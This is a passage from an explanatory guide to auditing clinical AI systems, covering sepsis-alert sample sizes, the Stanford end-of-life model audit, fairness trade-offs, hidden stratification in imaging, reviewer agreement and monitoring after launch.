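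The intended use also determines which predictions the auditor should count. An alert that fires after a doctor has recognized sepsis is little use to her. Dutta and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the scores that followed certain orders. Under the research definition, excluding scores that followed an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the ranking score. Excluding those that followed an order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75, although a measure of precision improved.

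Like positive predictive value, the ranking score depends on whether the auditor counts hospital stays or single predictions. In the Boston-area study by Tuttle and colleagues, it was 0.86 for stays and 0.62 for predictions. When counting stays, the method takes a sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, which is usually much shorter than a sepsis patient's stay.

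Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for some hours to reduce the load on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the ranking score for predictions fell to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that an early false alarm often silenced a later, correct one. An auditor should therefore test the alerts as the hospital will deliver them, with any silencing rule in place.

Thresholds do not transfer reliably between patient groups. Patel and colleagues compare two tests of Epic's end-of-life index at the same threshold. Sensitivity was 63% and specificity 70% in patients with metastatic cancer, but 23% and 98% in people aged 65 or over. A hospital can use its own data to choose a threshold, but performance measured on those same patients will tend to be overestimated. The auditor can avoid this by setting the threshold on the first part of the sample and testing it on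 the rest.

### How many patients the audit needs

The number of patients needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a proportion p to within d on either side, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs approximately

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

If the sensitivity of the invented hospital's sepsis alert is about 90%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or 139 sepsis cases. Because 5% of patients have sepsis, finding that many cases requires about 2,780 patients, and the hospital sees that many in under three weeks. A subgroup that makes up a tenth of patients has only about five sepsis cases a week, so collecting enough cases for an equally precise estimate takes 28 weeks.

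| Precision | Sepsis cases | Time for all patients | Time for a subgroup of one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points | 35 | 5 days | 7 weeks |
| Within 5 points | 139 | under 3 weeks | 28 weeks |
| Within 3 points | 385 | 8 weeks | 77 weeks |

Specificity is much quicker to estimate than sensitivity, because 95% of patients do not have sepsis. The hospital sees 139 patients without sepsis in about a day. A vendor could truthfully advertise a test on 1,000 patients that measured specificity well but sensitivity poorly.

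A large sample does not help if it leaves out the patients the system serves worst. Epic advises against relying on its second sepsis model in the first hour after arrival if a blood count is not yet available. Following this advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. The exclusion removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan therefore means catching only about 42% of all sepsis cases there. Excluding these patients is reasonable when comparing two models, but a hospital deciding how much to rely on the alert needs the lower figure.

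### An audit at Stanford

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes such an audit in unusual detail. Stanford's hospital wanted to identify seriously ill patients with whom doctors should discuss goals and wishes for future care. The auditors compared two models that predict a patient's risk of dying within a year. Epic's end-of-life index uses 46 inputs, and Stanford's own model uses 13,189.

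The auditors asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year, or within two years in primary care, because waiting to see who died would have delayed the audit too long. A "no" counted as a positive label, meaning the patient was a suitable candidate for the conversation. In primary care, 70 of 79 clinicians answered, encouraged by personally addressed bags of chocolates, and in hospital medicine, 18 of 22 did. Two oncologists, both co-authors, labeled all the cancer patients.

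The auditors had calculated in advance how many labels they needed. They wanted to know the ratio of positive labels to predicted deaths to within about a third. This takes fewer patients when the expected share of positive labels is higher, so they needed 176 patients in primary care, 66 in hospital medicine and only 19 in oncology. They collected more than that in every setting, which helped because 19 cancer patients would have been too few to compare subgroups.

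| Model and setting | Positive labels | Flagged by model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, primary care | 20% | 9% | 37% | 98% | 83% |
| Epic, oncology | 70% | 21% | 27% | 91% | 88% |
| Stanford, oncology | 69% | 75% | 89% | 57% | 82% |
| Epic, hospital medicine | 44% | 11% | 20% | 95% | 76% |
| Stanford, hospital medicine | 44% | 38% | 69% | 87% | 80% |

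Several of the clinicians considered positive predictive value the most important measure, and it was at least 76% everywhere. But a flag was more informative in some departments than in others. In primary care, a flag raised the probability of a positive label from 20% to 83%. In oncology, a flag from Stanford's model raised it only from 69% to 82%, and the model flagged three in four patients. A department with time for only a few conversations might prefer Epic's index despite its low sensitivity.

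Some comparisons favored Stanford's model. Its flags were already visible in the patient records, and one of the oncologists sometimes looked at them before labeling patients with rarer cancers. When the auditors linked the usable labels to predictions and patient data, they also lost 44% to 45% of the labels for Stanford's model and 25% to 27% for Epic's.

The calibration results are harder to interpret. In primary care there were 68 positive labels but only 16.4 predicted deaths. Epic's index may have greatly underestimated the risk, but the doctors had considered deaths within two years, while the index predicts deaths within one. Some patients whose deaths would not have surprised their doctors may also survive. The audit shows that the index and the doctors disagreed, but only data on later deaths could show which was closer.

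The work took an average of 115 person-hours per setting, spread over eight to ten months. Data processing and analysis took 48 of these hours and the sample-size calculation 15. Requesting the labels took 24, and organizing the chocolates another 24. The doctors needed only about seven hours to answer. Lu and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take 75 hours, since they could reuse their code and presentations.

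Ten clinicians and program leaders saw the results, and all said that overall and subgroup performance would affect their decision to use a model. This is weak evidence that audits change decisions, because Lu and colleagues asked about intentions and the audience included co-authors.

### Small subgroups and chance findings

At Stanford, doctors gave a positive label to 13 Hispanic men with cancer whose records listed their race as "Other", and Epic's index flagged none of them. Across all the cancer patients, it flagged 28 of 105.

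Lu and colleagues computed intervals by resampling, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed patients. With 0 of 13, every new sample also gives 0%, so the interval for sensitivity ran from 0% to 0%. That is too narrow, because 13 patients are too few for certainty. An exact calculation gives 0% to 25%. Lu and colleagues recognized this weakness of resampling in other small groups and recommend exact intervals for future audits. They also recommend reporting counts, because "0 of 13" is much more informative than "0%".

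If the index flagged patients without regard to group, it would miss all 13 of these men about 1.3% of the time. The auditors also compared the sexes, ten-year age bands, ethnic groups and combinations of these, so this result is less convincing than it would be if they had set out to test only this group. An auditor who tests ten independent subgroups at the 5% level has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false alarm even if the system treats every group alike.

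The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, a difference then counts only if chance would produce it less than 0.5% of the time, and the result for the 13 men no longer qualifies. But the correction also means that the auditor needs more cases to detect a real difference. Suppose sensitivity is 90% for most patients of the invented hospital but 80% in one subgroup. By the formula used earlier for a decline in sensitivity, the auditor needs 69 sepsis cases from the subgroup to have an 80% chance of detecting this with a single test, and 124 with the correction for ten tests. If the subgroup makes up one tenth of patients, collecting the cases takes 14 weeks without the correction and 25 weeks with it.

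Repeated observations of one patient are weaker evidence than the same number of observations of different patients. The oncology sample consisted of hospital stays, and some patients had more than one, so the 13 labels may belong to fewer than 13 men. Dutta and colleagues allowed for this by treating each patient's stays as related when they computed their intervals.

Even so, the auditors at Stanford had good reason to pursue the finding. The index predicted only 1.4 deaths among all the Hispanic men, with or without a positive label, and its predictions were further below the doctors' labels for them than for cancer patients in general. Age might be part of the explanation, because the index also flagged none of the 11 positive patients aged 21 to 40. The records of race and ethnicity may also be wrong, since earlier research at Stanford had found that they often differ from how patients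 identify themselves. The best next step would be to test only this group again in new patients, which would require no correction for other comparisons.

The opposite mistake is to be reassured when a test finds no significant difference. Suppose the sample from the invented hospital includes ten sepsis cases from one subgroup of patients, and the alert's true sensitivity for that subgroup is 70% instead of 90%. A test at the 5% level would detect the difference only 35% of the time. An auditor who reports "no difference found" should also report how large a difference the audit could have missed.

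### Why one system cannot be fair by every measure

Groups often differ in how common a condition is, and this affects almost every measure of performance. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the same threshold worked very differently at different ages.

| Age | Hospital stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 23% |
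| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 14% |

The model missed about two in three of the youngest patients with sepsis, and it raised a false alarm for about one in three of the oldest patients without it. The measure of fairness determines which group has more reason to complain. One common measure, equal calibration, requires that 20% of the patients given a predicted risk of 20% have sepsis in every group. Another, equal error rates, requires the same sensitivity and specificity in every group.

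A system generally cannot achieve both if the condition is more common in one group. Suppose that software gives every patient a sepsis risk of either 30% or 1%, and that both figures are exactly right for younger and older patients alike. A risk of 30% triggers an alert.

| | 1,000 younger patients | 1,000 older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Given a 30% risk | 100, of whom 30 have sepsis | 300, of whom 90 have sepsis |
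| Given a 1% risk | 900, of whom 9 have sepsis | 700, of whom 7 have sepsis |
| Sensitivity | 30/39 = 77% | 90/97 = 93% |
| Specificity | 891/961 = 93% | 693/903 = 77% |

The software is perfectly calibrated for both young and old patients, yet it misses a larger share of sepsis cases among the young and raises more false alarms among the old.

The conflict does not depend on these numbers. Let p be the share of a group that has the condition, a the average risk the software gives to those who have it, and b the average risk it gives to those who do not. The average risk for the whole group is p × a + (1 − p) × b. If the software is calibrated, this average must equal p:

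p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, and therefore p × (1 − a + b) = b

For risk scores, equal error rates mean that a and b are the same in both groups. The equation then has to hold for two different values of p, which is possible only if b = 0 and a = 1. The software would have to give a risk of 100% to everyone with the condition and 0% to everyone else, so any software that makes mistakes fails at least one of the two measures. With a yes-or-no alert, error rates can still match by coincidence.

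The hospital could lower the threshold for younger patients to miss fewer of them. An alert would then mean a lower risk for a young patient than for an old one. Calibration probably matters most if doctors act on the displayed percentage, but missed cases may matter more if each alert just sends a nurse to examine the patient. One clinician surveyed at Stanford likewise thought that a model's fairness depended on its use, since greater sensitivity for one group could help or harm it.

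The auditor should agree on the performance measure with clinicians before looking at the results, because a different measure can change the conclusion. Tuttle and colleagues describe performance as similar across racial groups, and ranking scores were between 0.84 and 0.90. But among patients without sepsis, 15% of white patients had a false alarm, compared with 6% of Black patients. All these comparisons also assume that the reference standard is equally accurate for every group. That assumption failed in a well-known case where health spending was used as a measure of illness.

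### Use, restricted use or rejection

An auditor can make a clear recommendation only if the hospital has decided beforehand what performance is good enough. Suppose the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 80%. If the alert catches 125 of 139 sepsis cases, the confidence interval runs from 84% to 94%, and the alert passes. In a subgroup with a tenth of the cases, it might catch 12 of 14, or 86%, but the interval runs from about 60% to 96%, so the auditor cannot tell whether the alert meets the requirement. The hospital could extend the silent test for this subgroup, or start using the alert with a warning that its sensitivity there is unknown.

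Restricted use makes sense when a system works well in only part of the hospital. At Mass General Brigham, an alert's ranking score for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital with such results could introduce the alert in the emergency department first.

To decide whether to use or reject a system, the auditor can calculate its "net benefit", which is the number of cases caught minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by its harm relative to a missed case. If missing a case is nine times as harmful as treating a patient unnecessarily, each false alarm counts as one ninth. The invented alert then has a net benefit of 45 − 95/9, or about 34 cases per 1,000 patients. The first Epic model at Michigan caught about 22 cases per 1,000 hospital stays and raised 159 false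 alarms, so its net benefit was about 4. If a missed case were only seven times as harmful, the net benefit would be slightly negative, and the hospital would do better without the alert.

This calculation assumes that doctors treat every patient with an alert and nobody else. In practice they would recognize some cases without help and dismiss some false alarms. A silent test cannot show how the alert changes their decisions, so even a good result justifies only a cautious start, with further testing after launch.

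### Looking for the causes of errors

Averages and intervals show how often a system fails but seldom why. In 2022 Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues proposed a broader procedure, the "medical algorithmic audit", which starts from the ways in which a system could harm patients. It has these stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the system is for, what benefit it should bring and what harm it could do.
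2. **Mapping.** They trace the path from the input data to the clinical decision, list what could go wrong at each point, and rank these failures by risk.
3. **Collecting evidence.** They gather the software, descriptions of its training data, test data and the results of earlier evaluations.
4. **Testing.** They examine individual errors for common features, measure performance in subgroups, and try out difficult or altered inputs.
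5. **Reflection.** They decide how to reduce the risks they have found, by changing either the software or the way clinicians use it.
6. **Planning the next audit.** They decide when and how to test the system again.

In the second stage, the auditors of the sepsis alert might find that one ward enters blood pressure readings two hours late. They could then compare that ward with the others, instead of hoping that the problem would show up in a comparison by age or sex. Making a few well-chosen comparisons, rather than many, also reduces the risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real one.

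Statistical skill alone will not produce such a list of possible failures. Oala, Murchison and colleagues (2021) argue in *Machine Learning for Health* that an audit team needs technical, clinical and regulatory expertise and must be able to combine them. Their paper is an editorial about work in progress, so this is a considered opinion, not a finding about which teams discover more errors.

### How many hospitals test their systems

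The latest figures on testing in American hospitals come from a 2024 survey analyzed in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). Among hospitals that used predictive models, 66% had tested most or all of them for accuracy on their own data, 53% had tested most or all for bias, and 53% monitored most or all after launch. About 47% did all three, while 33% did none of the three for most of their models.

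About half of the targeted hospitals responded to the survey, and the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology answered for each one. The survey did not measure how thorough the tests were, so a hospital that examined 20 sepsis cases could give the same answer as one that examined 2,000.

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI, but they give no new testing rates. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 evaluations of AI systems for emergency departments. Eight had tested the system live or prospectively, and seven had relied only on past records.

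Staff time is one obstacle. At 115 hours each, ten audits would take one full-time employee more than half a year. Small hospitals also have too few patients to test a system quickly, and about half of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. A hospital with a tenth of the invented hospital's patients would need 28 weeks to estimate the sepsis alert's overall sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, and more than five years for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of its patients. It could pool its data with similar hospitals, but the auditor would need to check whether the results differ between them.

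## The medical knowledge an audit needs

An audit compares a system's output with a column of data, such as a list of the patients who had sepsis. Statistics can show how closely the two agree, but not whether the column records what doctors care about. Laux suggested that an auditor may need advanced statistical training more than a full medical education. Several well-documented audits show which problems statistics alone would have revealed and which also required medical knowledge.

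### A score that predicted costs instead of illness

American health systems often use software to choose patients for care-management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, where it had scored 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically selected the top-scoring 3% of patients for its program.

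The software predicted patients' medical costs for the coming year about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients' costs averaged $35,541 and white patients' costs averaged $34,059. An auditor who compared the scores with costs would have approved the software. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold, Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

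The researchers found the gap with statistics but needed knowledge of American health care to explain it. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care such as transport and work, and to distrust and unequal treatment within the health system. Low spending can therefore reflect unmet need. The researchers also used medical knowledge to choose other measures of illness, such as blood pressure and kidney function, which showed the same pattern.

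Seeing that costs and illness differ did not require a medical degree, since a health economist would also know this. The doctors who used the scores had medical training but did not correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores, and this difference could easily be due to chance.

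Newer statistical methods can search for hidden errors without a list of subgroups. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data from the Obermeyer study. They converted the cost-based score into a prediction of chronic illness, then sorted the data into "pockets" of patients who were similar in the features that predict illness. This prediction showed no detectable error overall, but it underestimated illness in a pocket with a third of the data and overestimated it elsewhere. Black patients were overrepresented in that pocket, and a racial gap remained within it. The method found these errors only because the researchers had chosen illness as the outcome, and they note that an audit against costs alone could not have detected the problem.

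*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing systems before use, sets three conditions for choosing a measure of need. The measure must not derive from the outcome that the model learned to predict, it must come from outside the model's data pipeline, and a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of how much care patients use. A statistician can check the first two conditions but needs a clinician for the third.

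### A true pattern that is dangerous to act on

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a newer type of model on data from that project (*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). The pattern was real because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients.

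A silent test would not have exposed the danger. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 20% die if they are treated at home. A model trained on hospital records would predict a 5% risk of death for them. The silent test would confirm this figure, because doctors would still be sending these patients to intensive care. If the hospital then relied on the model and treated them at home, 20% of them would die.

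Whether such a model is good therefore depends on its use. In slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana called the pneumonia model good for health insurers but said it needed repair before doctors used it to decide on treatment.

Most people would find it odd that a model links asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia, so it didn't take a doctor to notice this pattern. Other patterns are less obvious, such as the newer model's link between a history of chest pain and a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. A statistician can learn to ask what treatment a group received, but needs someone who knows the hospital's practice to answer.

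An auditor also needs medical knowledge to understand how a hospital records its data. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, because the database used 0 for values that were normal or that nobody had measured. Any auditor would question a heart rate of 0, but one who did not know the normal range for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, could take the many zeros recorded for it as real results.

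Caruana and colleagues could see these patterns because their model displays the effect of each input. The original project had also trained neural networks, which predicted deaths more accurately but did not show what they had learned. The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they could not tell what similar patterns remained.

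### Chest drains and the choice of subgroups

An auditor can compare subgroups only after someone has defined them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The model's overall ranking score was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

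After the radiologist labeled the drains, the researchers scored the model separately on cases with a drain (0.94) and cases without one (0.77). Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model was worse at finding untreated patients, who were in much greater danger.

The data had no column for drains, so comparing patients by age or sex would not have revealed the problem. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could find it by sorting the pneumothorax cases into clusters. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the images showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. An auditor without medical training could have found these clusters but would have needed someone to recognize the tube and explain why it mattered. The method failed to separate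 the known subgroups in a second set of images, of bones and joints.

Medical knowledge also helps an auditor decide which gaps matter less, because a larger gap is not necessarily more dangerous. On the bone and joint images, the ranking score was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. This gap was larger than the one between all pneumothorax cases and those without a drain. Yet Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered it unlikely to matter clinically, because degenerative disease is rarely a serious or unexpected finding.

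Once a radiologist has identified such a problem, people with less training can check for it elsewhere. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, MedCLIP, on images from the same collection. Non-experts had labeled the drains in images with a pneumothorax, and software had labeled the rest. The model scored 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on those without, a much smaller gap.

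MedCLIP may rely less on drains, but wrong labels could also have hidden part of the gap. When the researchers looked at five images, they found drains in three that the software had labeled as having none. Five images are too few to estimate how often this happens. In another collection, they found an X-ray of a skull labeled with lung diseases, a mistake that can be spotted without a radiologist.

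### Distinguishing medical signs from artifacts

Some systems rely on features that are hard to put into words. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), audited five systems that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. They used image-generating software to alter each photograph into two versions, one that the system under test classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists, who did not know the system's verdicts, then independently described how the two versions differed. Together they covered thousands of images.

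The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. But several systems were also affected by the pinkness of the surrounding skin, which probably reflected lighting or camera settings. The researchers confirmed this effect by shifting the colors of 20,260 images. A pinker tint made one system less likely to report melanoma and another more likely. Dermatologists had identified the suspicious feature, but the experiment that tested it required no medical knowledge.

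Other features were harder to classify. Brown spots on the surrounding skin may indicate sun exposure, which increases the risk of melanoma, but established diagnostic guidelines do not mention them. DeGrave and colleagues also concede that human biases may have kept the dermatologists from noticing patterns specific to AI. Medical training can therefore cause an auditor to miss some patterns even though it helps them recognize others.

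*RoentMod* (2025) uses a similar method for chest X-rays. Software modified the images, and radiologists evaluated the results. Tests indicated that leading models for diagnosing several conditions at once may use shortcuts.

Shortcuts can also involve real biology. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues examined models that predict genetic features of tumors from microscope images. One such feature is a BRAF gene mutation, which often occurs with microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. A model can learn to detect the instability and so appear to detect the mutation. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026) reports that accuracy fell substantially when models were tested on a single type of tumor, such as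 only those with the instability.

Separating patients into such groups is a routine statistical method, but the auditor has to know which feature to group them by. It also helps to know what doctors can already do. For some tasks, the models were just over 80% accurate, compared with about 75% for a prediction based only on tumor grade, which pathologists assess anyway.

A biased system can look fair if the auditor chooses the wrong data columns to examine. *KAISEN* (2026) describes software that looks for the source of a disparity between groups, using columns that the auditor selects. In 48 test runs, the researchers planted a bias in the model but gave the software unrelated columns. The software reported no material disparity in 36 runs and attributed the disparity to faulty labels in the other 12. The paper recommends that auditors choose the columns in advance and justify them with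 knowledge of the field.

### When the medical standard is itself in doubt

Clinicians can also be wrong about what counts as the truth. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a study by Pierson and colleagues on knee arthritis. Doctors grade its severity on X-rays with a scale developed in the 1960s in a white British population. Black and poorer patients in the United States report more pain than others, and the grades explain little of the difference.

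Pierson and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict the pain that patients reported, and it explained much more of the difference than doctors' grades did. An auditor who compared the algorithm with those grades would have counted some of its most useful predictions as errors. Statistics exposed a weakness in a medical standard but did not explain the cause. The researchers assumed that the cause lay in the knee, but could not say which features the algorithm had used.

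Different medical tests can also disagree about the same patient. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* notes that laboratories test for microsatellite instability in several ways, including tissue staining and DNA analysis. An AI may agree less well with one of these tests than with another because the tests detect different biological features. The auditor needs to know which test produced the label before calling a mismatch an error.

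### Finding the missed cases in patient charts

Even with an agreed definition of sepsis, someone has to read the charts. In the invented hospital, reviewing a week's 140 alerts would identify 45 true cases. The 860 patients without an alert include only 5 missed cases, so reviewers would have to read about 1,720 charts to find ten. At ten minutes per chart, that would take about 287 hours.

A clinician might suggest starting with patients who received antibiotics. Suppose 60 of the 860 did, including 4 of the 5 missed cases. Reviewers would then find ten missed cases in about 150 charts, or two and a half weeks' worth of such patients. But they would overlook patients whose sepsis no doctor had treated, whom an alert might help most.

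A statistician would therefore add a random sample of the other patients, who would number 2,000 over the same period. Even if reviewers read 200 of their charts and found no sepsis, up to 1.5% of these patients, or 30 of the 2,000, could still have it.

Small errors by reviewers can also distort the result. Suppose the reviewers recognize every case of sepsis but also diagnose it in 1% of patients who do not have it. Among the 855 patients with neither sepsis nor an alert, they would report about 9 misses that never happened, more than the 5 real ones. The alert's sensitivity would appear to be 77% instead of 90%. A second reviewer could correct most of these errors by rereading only the 60 or so charts that the first had labeled as sepsis, unless both made the same mistakes.

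### Thirty radiologists check an AI

*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) describes a large review of this kind at Medica, a British company whose radiologists read scans for hospitals remotely. Medica uses software that marks bleeding on head CT scans. Thirty radiologists checked its results on 1,315 scans from 44 hospitals. The researchers had calculated that they needed 100 to 125 scans with bleeding, and they got 112.

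| | Radiologist: bleeding | Radiologist: no bleeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: bleeding | 96 | 69 | 165 |
| Software: no bleeding | 16 | 1,134 | 1,150 |
| Total | 112 | 1,203 | 1,315 |

By the radiologists' standard, the software caught 86% of the scans with bleeding, and 58% of its alarms were correct. Anyone with the table could calculate these figures, but the radiologists could also explain most of the errors. They attributed 21 of the 69 false alarms to blurring from movement, 15 to tumors and 14 to calcified structures. Nine of the 16 missed cases were bleeds in the space around the brain, nearly all of them small. A hospital could then warn its staff that blurred scans can cause false alarms.

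Only one radiologist judged each scan. The radiologists looked at the scan first, but they saw the software's result and the original report before giving their verdict, which may have swayed some of them toward the software. Several of the paper's authors work for Qure.ai, which makes the software.

### Measuring disagreement between reviewers

Because each scan had only one reviewer, the audit could not show how often two radiologists would have disagreed. To find out, an auditor can ask two people to judge the same sample independently. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but this can be high for a rare condition even if they never agree on who has it. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

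kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Pettet and colleagues used kappa to measure how much the software and the radiologists agreed beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The software and the radiologists agreed on 93.5% of scans. The software reported bleeding on 12.5% of scans and the radiologists on 8.5%. Random verdicts at these rates would agree on 0.125 × 0.085 + 0.875 × 0.915, or about 81% of scans. Kappa is therefore (0.935 − 0.811) / (1 − 0.811), or 0.66.

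Another measure, Gwet's AC1, gives 0.92 for the same scans because its estimate of chance agreement is only 19%. Pettet and colleagues prefer it on the grounds that kappa can be misleadingly low when a condition is rare. Their conclusion that agreement was "very good" depends partly on this choice.

An auditor can avoid the dispute by reporting agreement separately for positive and negative verdicts. The software reported bleeding on 165 scans and the radiologists on 112, which makes 277 positive verdicts. Of these, 192 came from scans on which both reported bleeding, so agreement on positive verdicts was 69%. Agreement on negative verdicts was 96%.

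These figures do not show why reviewers disagree. If one doctor overlooked a laboratory result, the other can point it out. If they use different definitions of sepsis, they need a written rule before they continue. If the chart does not contain enough information, a third reviewer may have to decide, or the auditor can report how much the results change depending on whether the case counts as sepsis. Someone with clinical knowledge has to read the charts to tell which of these happened.

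### Grading a language model's advice

Advice from a language model is harder to score than an alert. An answer may name the correct diagnosis but leave out an urgent test, or recommend a suitable drug at a dangerous dose. Auditors can score such answers with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover and errors it should avoid, each with a weight. Clinicians should write the rubric, because they know which omissions could harm a patient. A statistician can test whether different graders give the same answer the same score, and identify the rubric items they disagree on.

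AI models can do some of the checking. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of MedCalc-Bench, a test in which language models calculate medical scores from patient descriptions. An AI model checked 1,047 entries in the answer key and flagged those that seemed wrong. A physician then reviewed seven of the likely errors that fell within his specialty.

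A check on seven cases is a weak test of an AI reviewer. Even if the physician had agreed with all seven, the share of correct flags could be as low as 59%. Reviewing only flagged entries also doesn't measure the errors that the AI missed, so the physician would have to review some unflagged entries too.

A hospital could use an AI model to search patient charts for missed sepsis. If the model flagged 4 of the 5 missed cases each week, along with 5% of the patients without sepsis, clinicians would have to read about 47 charts instead of 860. If clinicians didn't check the flagged charts, the model would have to wrongly diagnose sepsis in far fewer than 1% of patients, because a 1% rate was enough to reduce the apparent sensitivity to 77%. A good model may achieve this, but a trial on 200 charts would be too small to prove it. Human reviewers should have to meet the same standard.

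### What an auditor can leave to a clinician

Laux is right that an auditor may not need a full medical education. But each of these audits drew on someone's knowledge of medicine or health care, and that person had to do more than answer a statistician's questions. The radiologist found the problem with chest drains while looking through the model's errors, and a statistician would have had no particular reason to ask about drains. If an auditor consults a clinician only when a result looks strange, a model with good test results may never get a clinical review.

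These examples cannot show how often a statistician working alone would have found the same problems. Most are audits that found something striking, and researchers may be less likely to publish audits that didn't. The examples do suggest which knowledge the auditor needs personally and which a clinician on the team can provide.

| Task | What the auditor must know | What a clinician can provide |
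|---|---|---|
| Choose the outcome | How the hospital's data arise, and what a bill or diagnosis code leaves out | A measure of illness that suits the system's purpose |
| Check whether patterns are safe to act on | That past treatment affects the outcomes from which a model learns | Which patients usually get special treatment, and why |
| Choose subgroups | That the important groups may be missing from the records | Which groups to label, and how harmful an error would be in each |
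| Establish who had the condition | How reviewers' errors distort the results | The diagnosis in each chart or image |
| Grade written advice | How to test a rubric and the people or models that apply it | The rubric itself |

The medical knowledge that auditors themselves need is mostly about how hospitals treat patients and record what they do, with little anatomy or pharmacology. A statistician could learn much of this by following some patients' records from admission to discharge with a nurse or doctor. To reduce the risk from what the statistician still does not know, the audit plan can require a clinician to read the list of inputs before testing and to examine a sample of errors afterward, even if the results look good.

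## Monitoring a system in use and acting on reports

A system that passes every test before launch can get worse afterward because of drift, a change over time in patients, data or practice that alters the system's performance. For example, a laboratory may start reporting a blood test in different units, or a hospital may open a cancer ward whose patients often resemble sepsis patients. Auditors therefore have to keep measuring the system while staff use it, and they need reports from the bedside about faults that don't show up in their measurements.

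### Figures available before the diagnoses

Reviewers in the hypothetical hospital may need a month to read the charts and determine who had sepsis. Until then, auditors can track figures that the software produces as it runs.

| Figure | When it arrives | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with missing inputs | Same day | A broken connection to the laboratory |
| Number of alerts | Same day | A surge of false alarms; an alert that has stopped working |
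| Average predicted risk | Same day | A change in the patients or the data |
| Override rate | Within days | A change in the alerts or in the doctors |
| Positive predictive value | After reviewers read the charts of patients with alerts | More false alarms |
| Sensitivity and calibration | After reviewers also read a sample of the other charts | Missed cases; predicted risks that are too high or too low |

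The early figures reveal some faults quickly but are nearly useless for detecting others. The sepsis alert fires about 140 times a week, and chance alone will rarely move that number outside the range of 110 to 170. If specificity falls from 90% to 80%, the number rises to 235, which an auditor would notice in the first week. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the number drops only to 135, which would go unnoticed because it is well within the usual variation.

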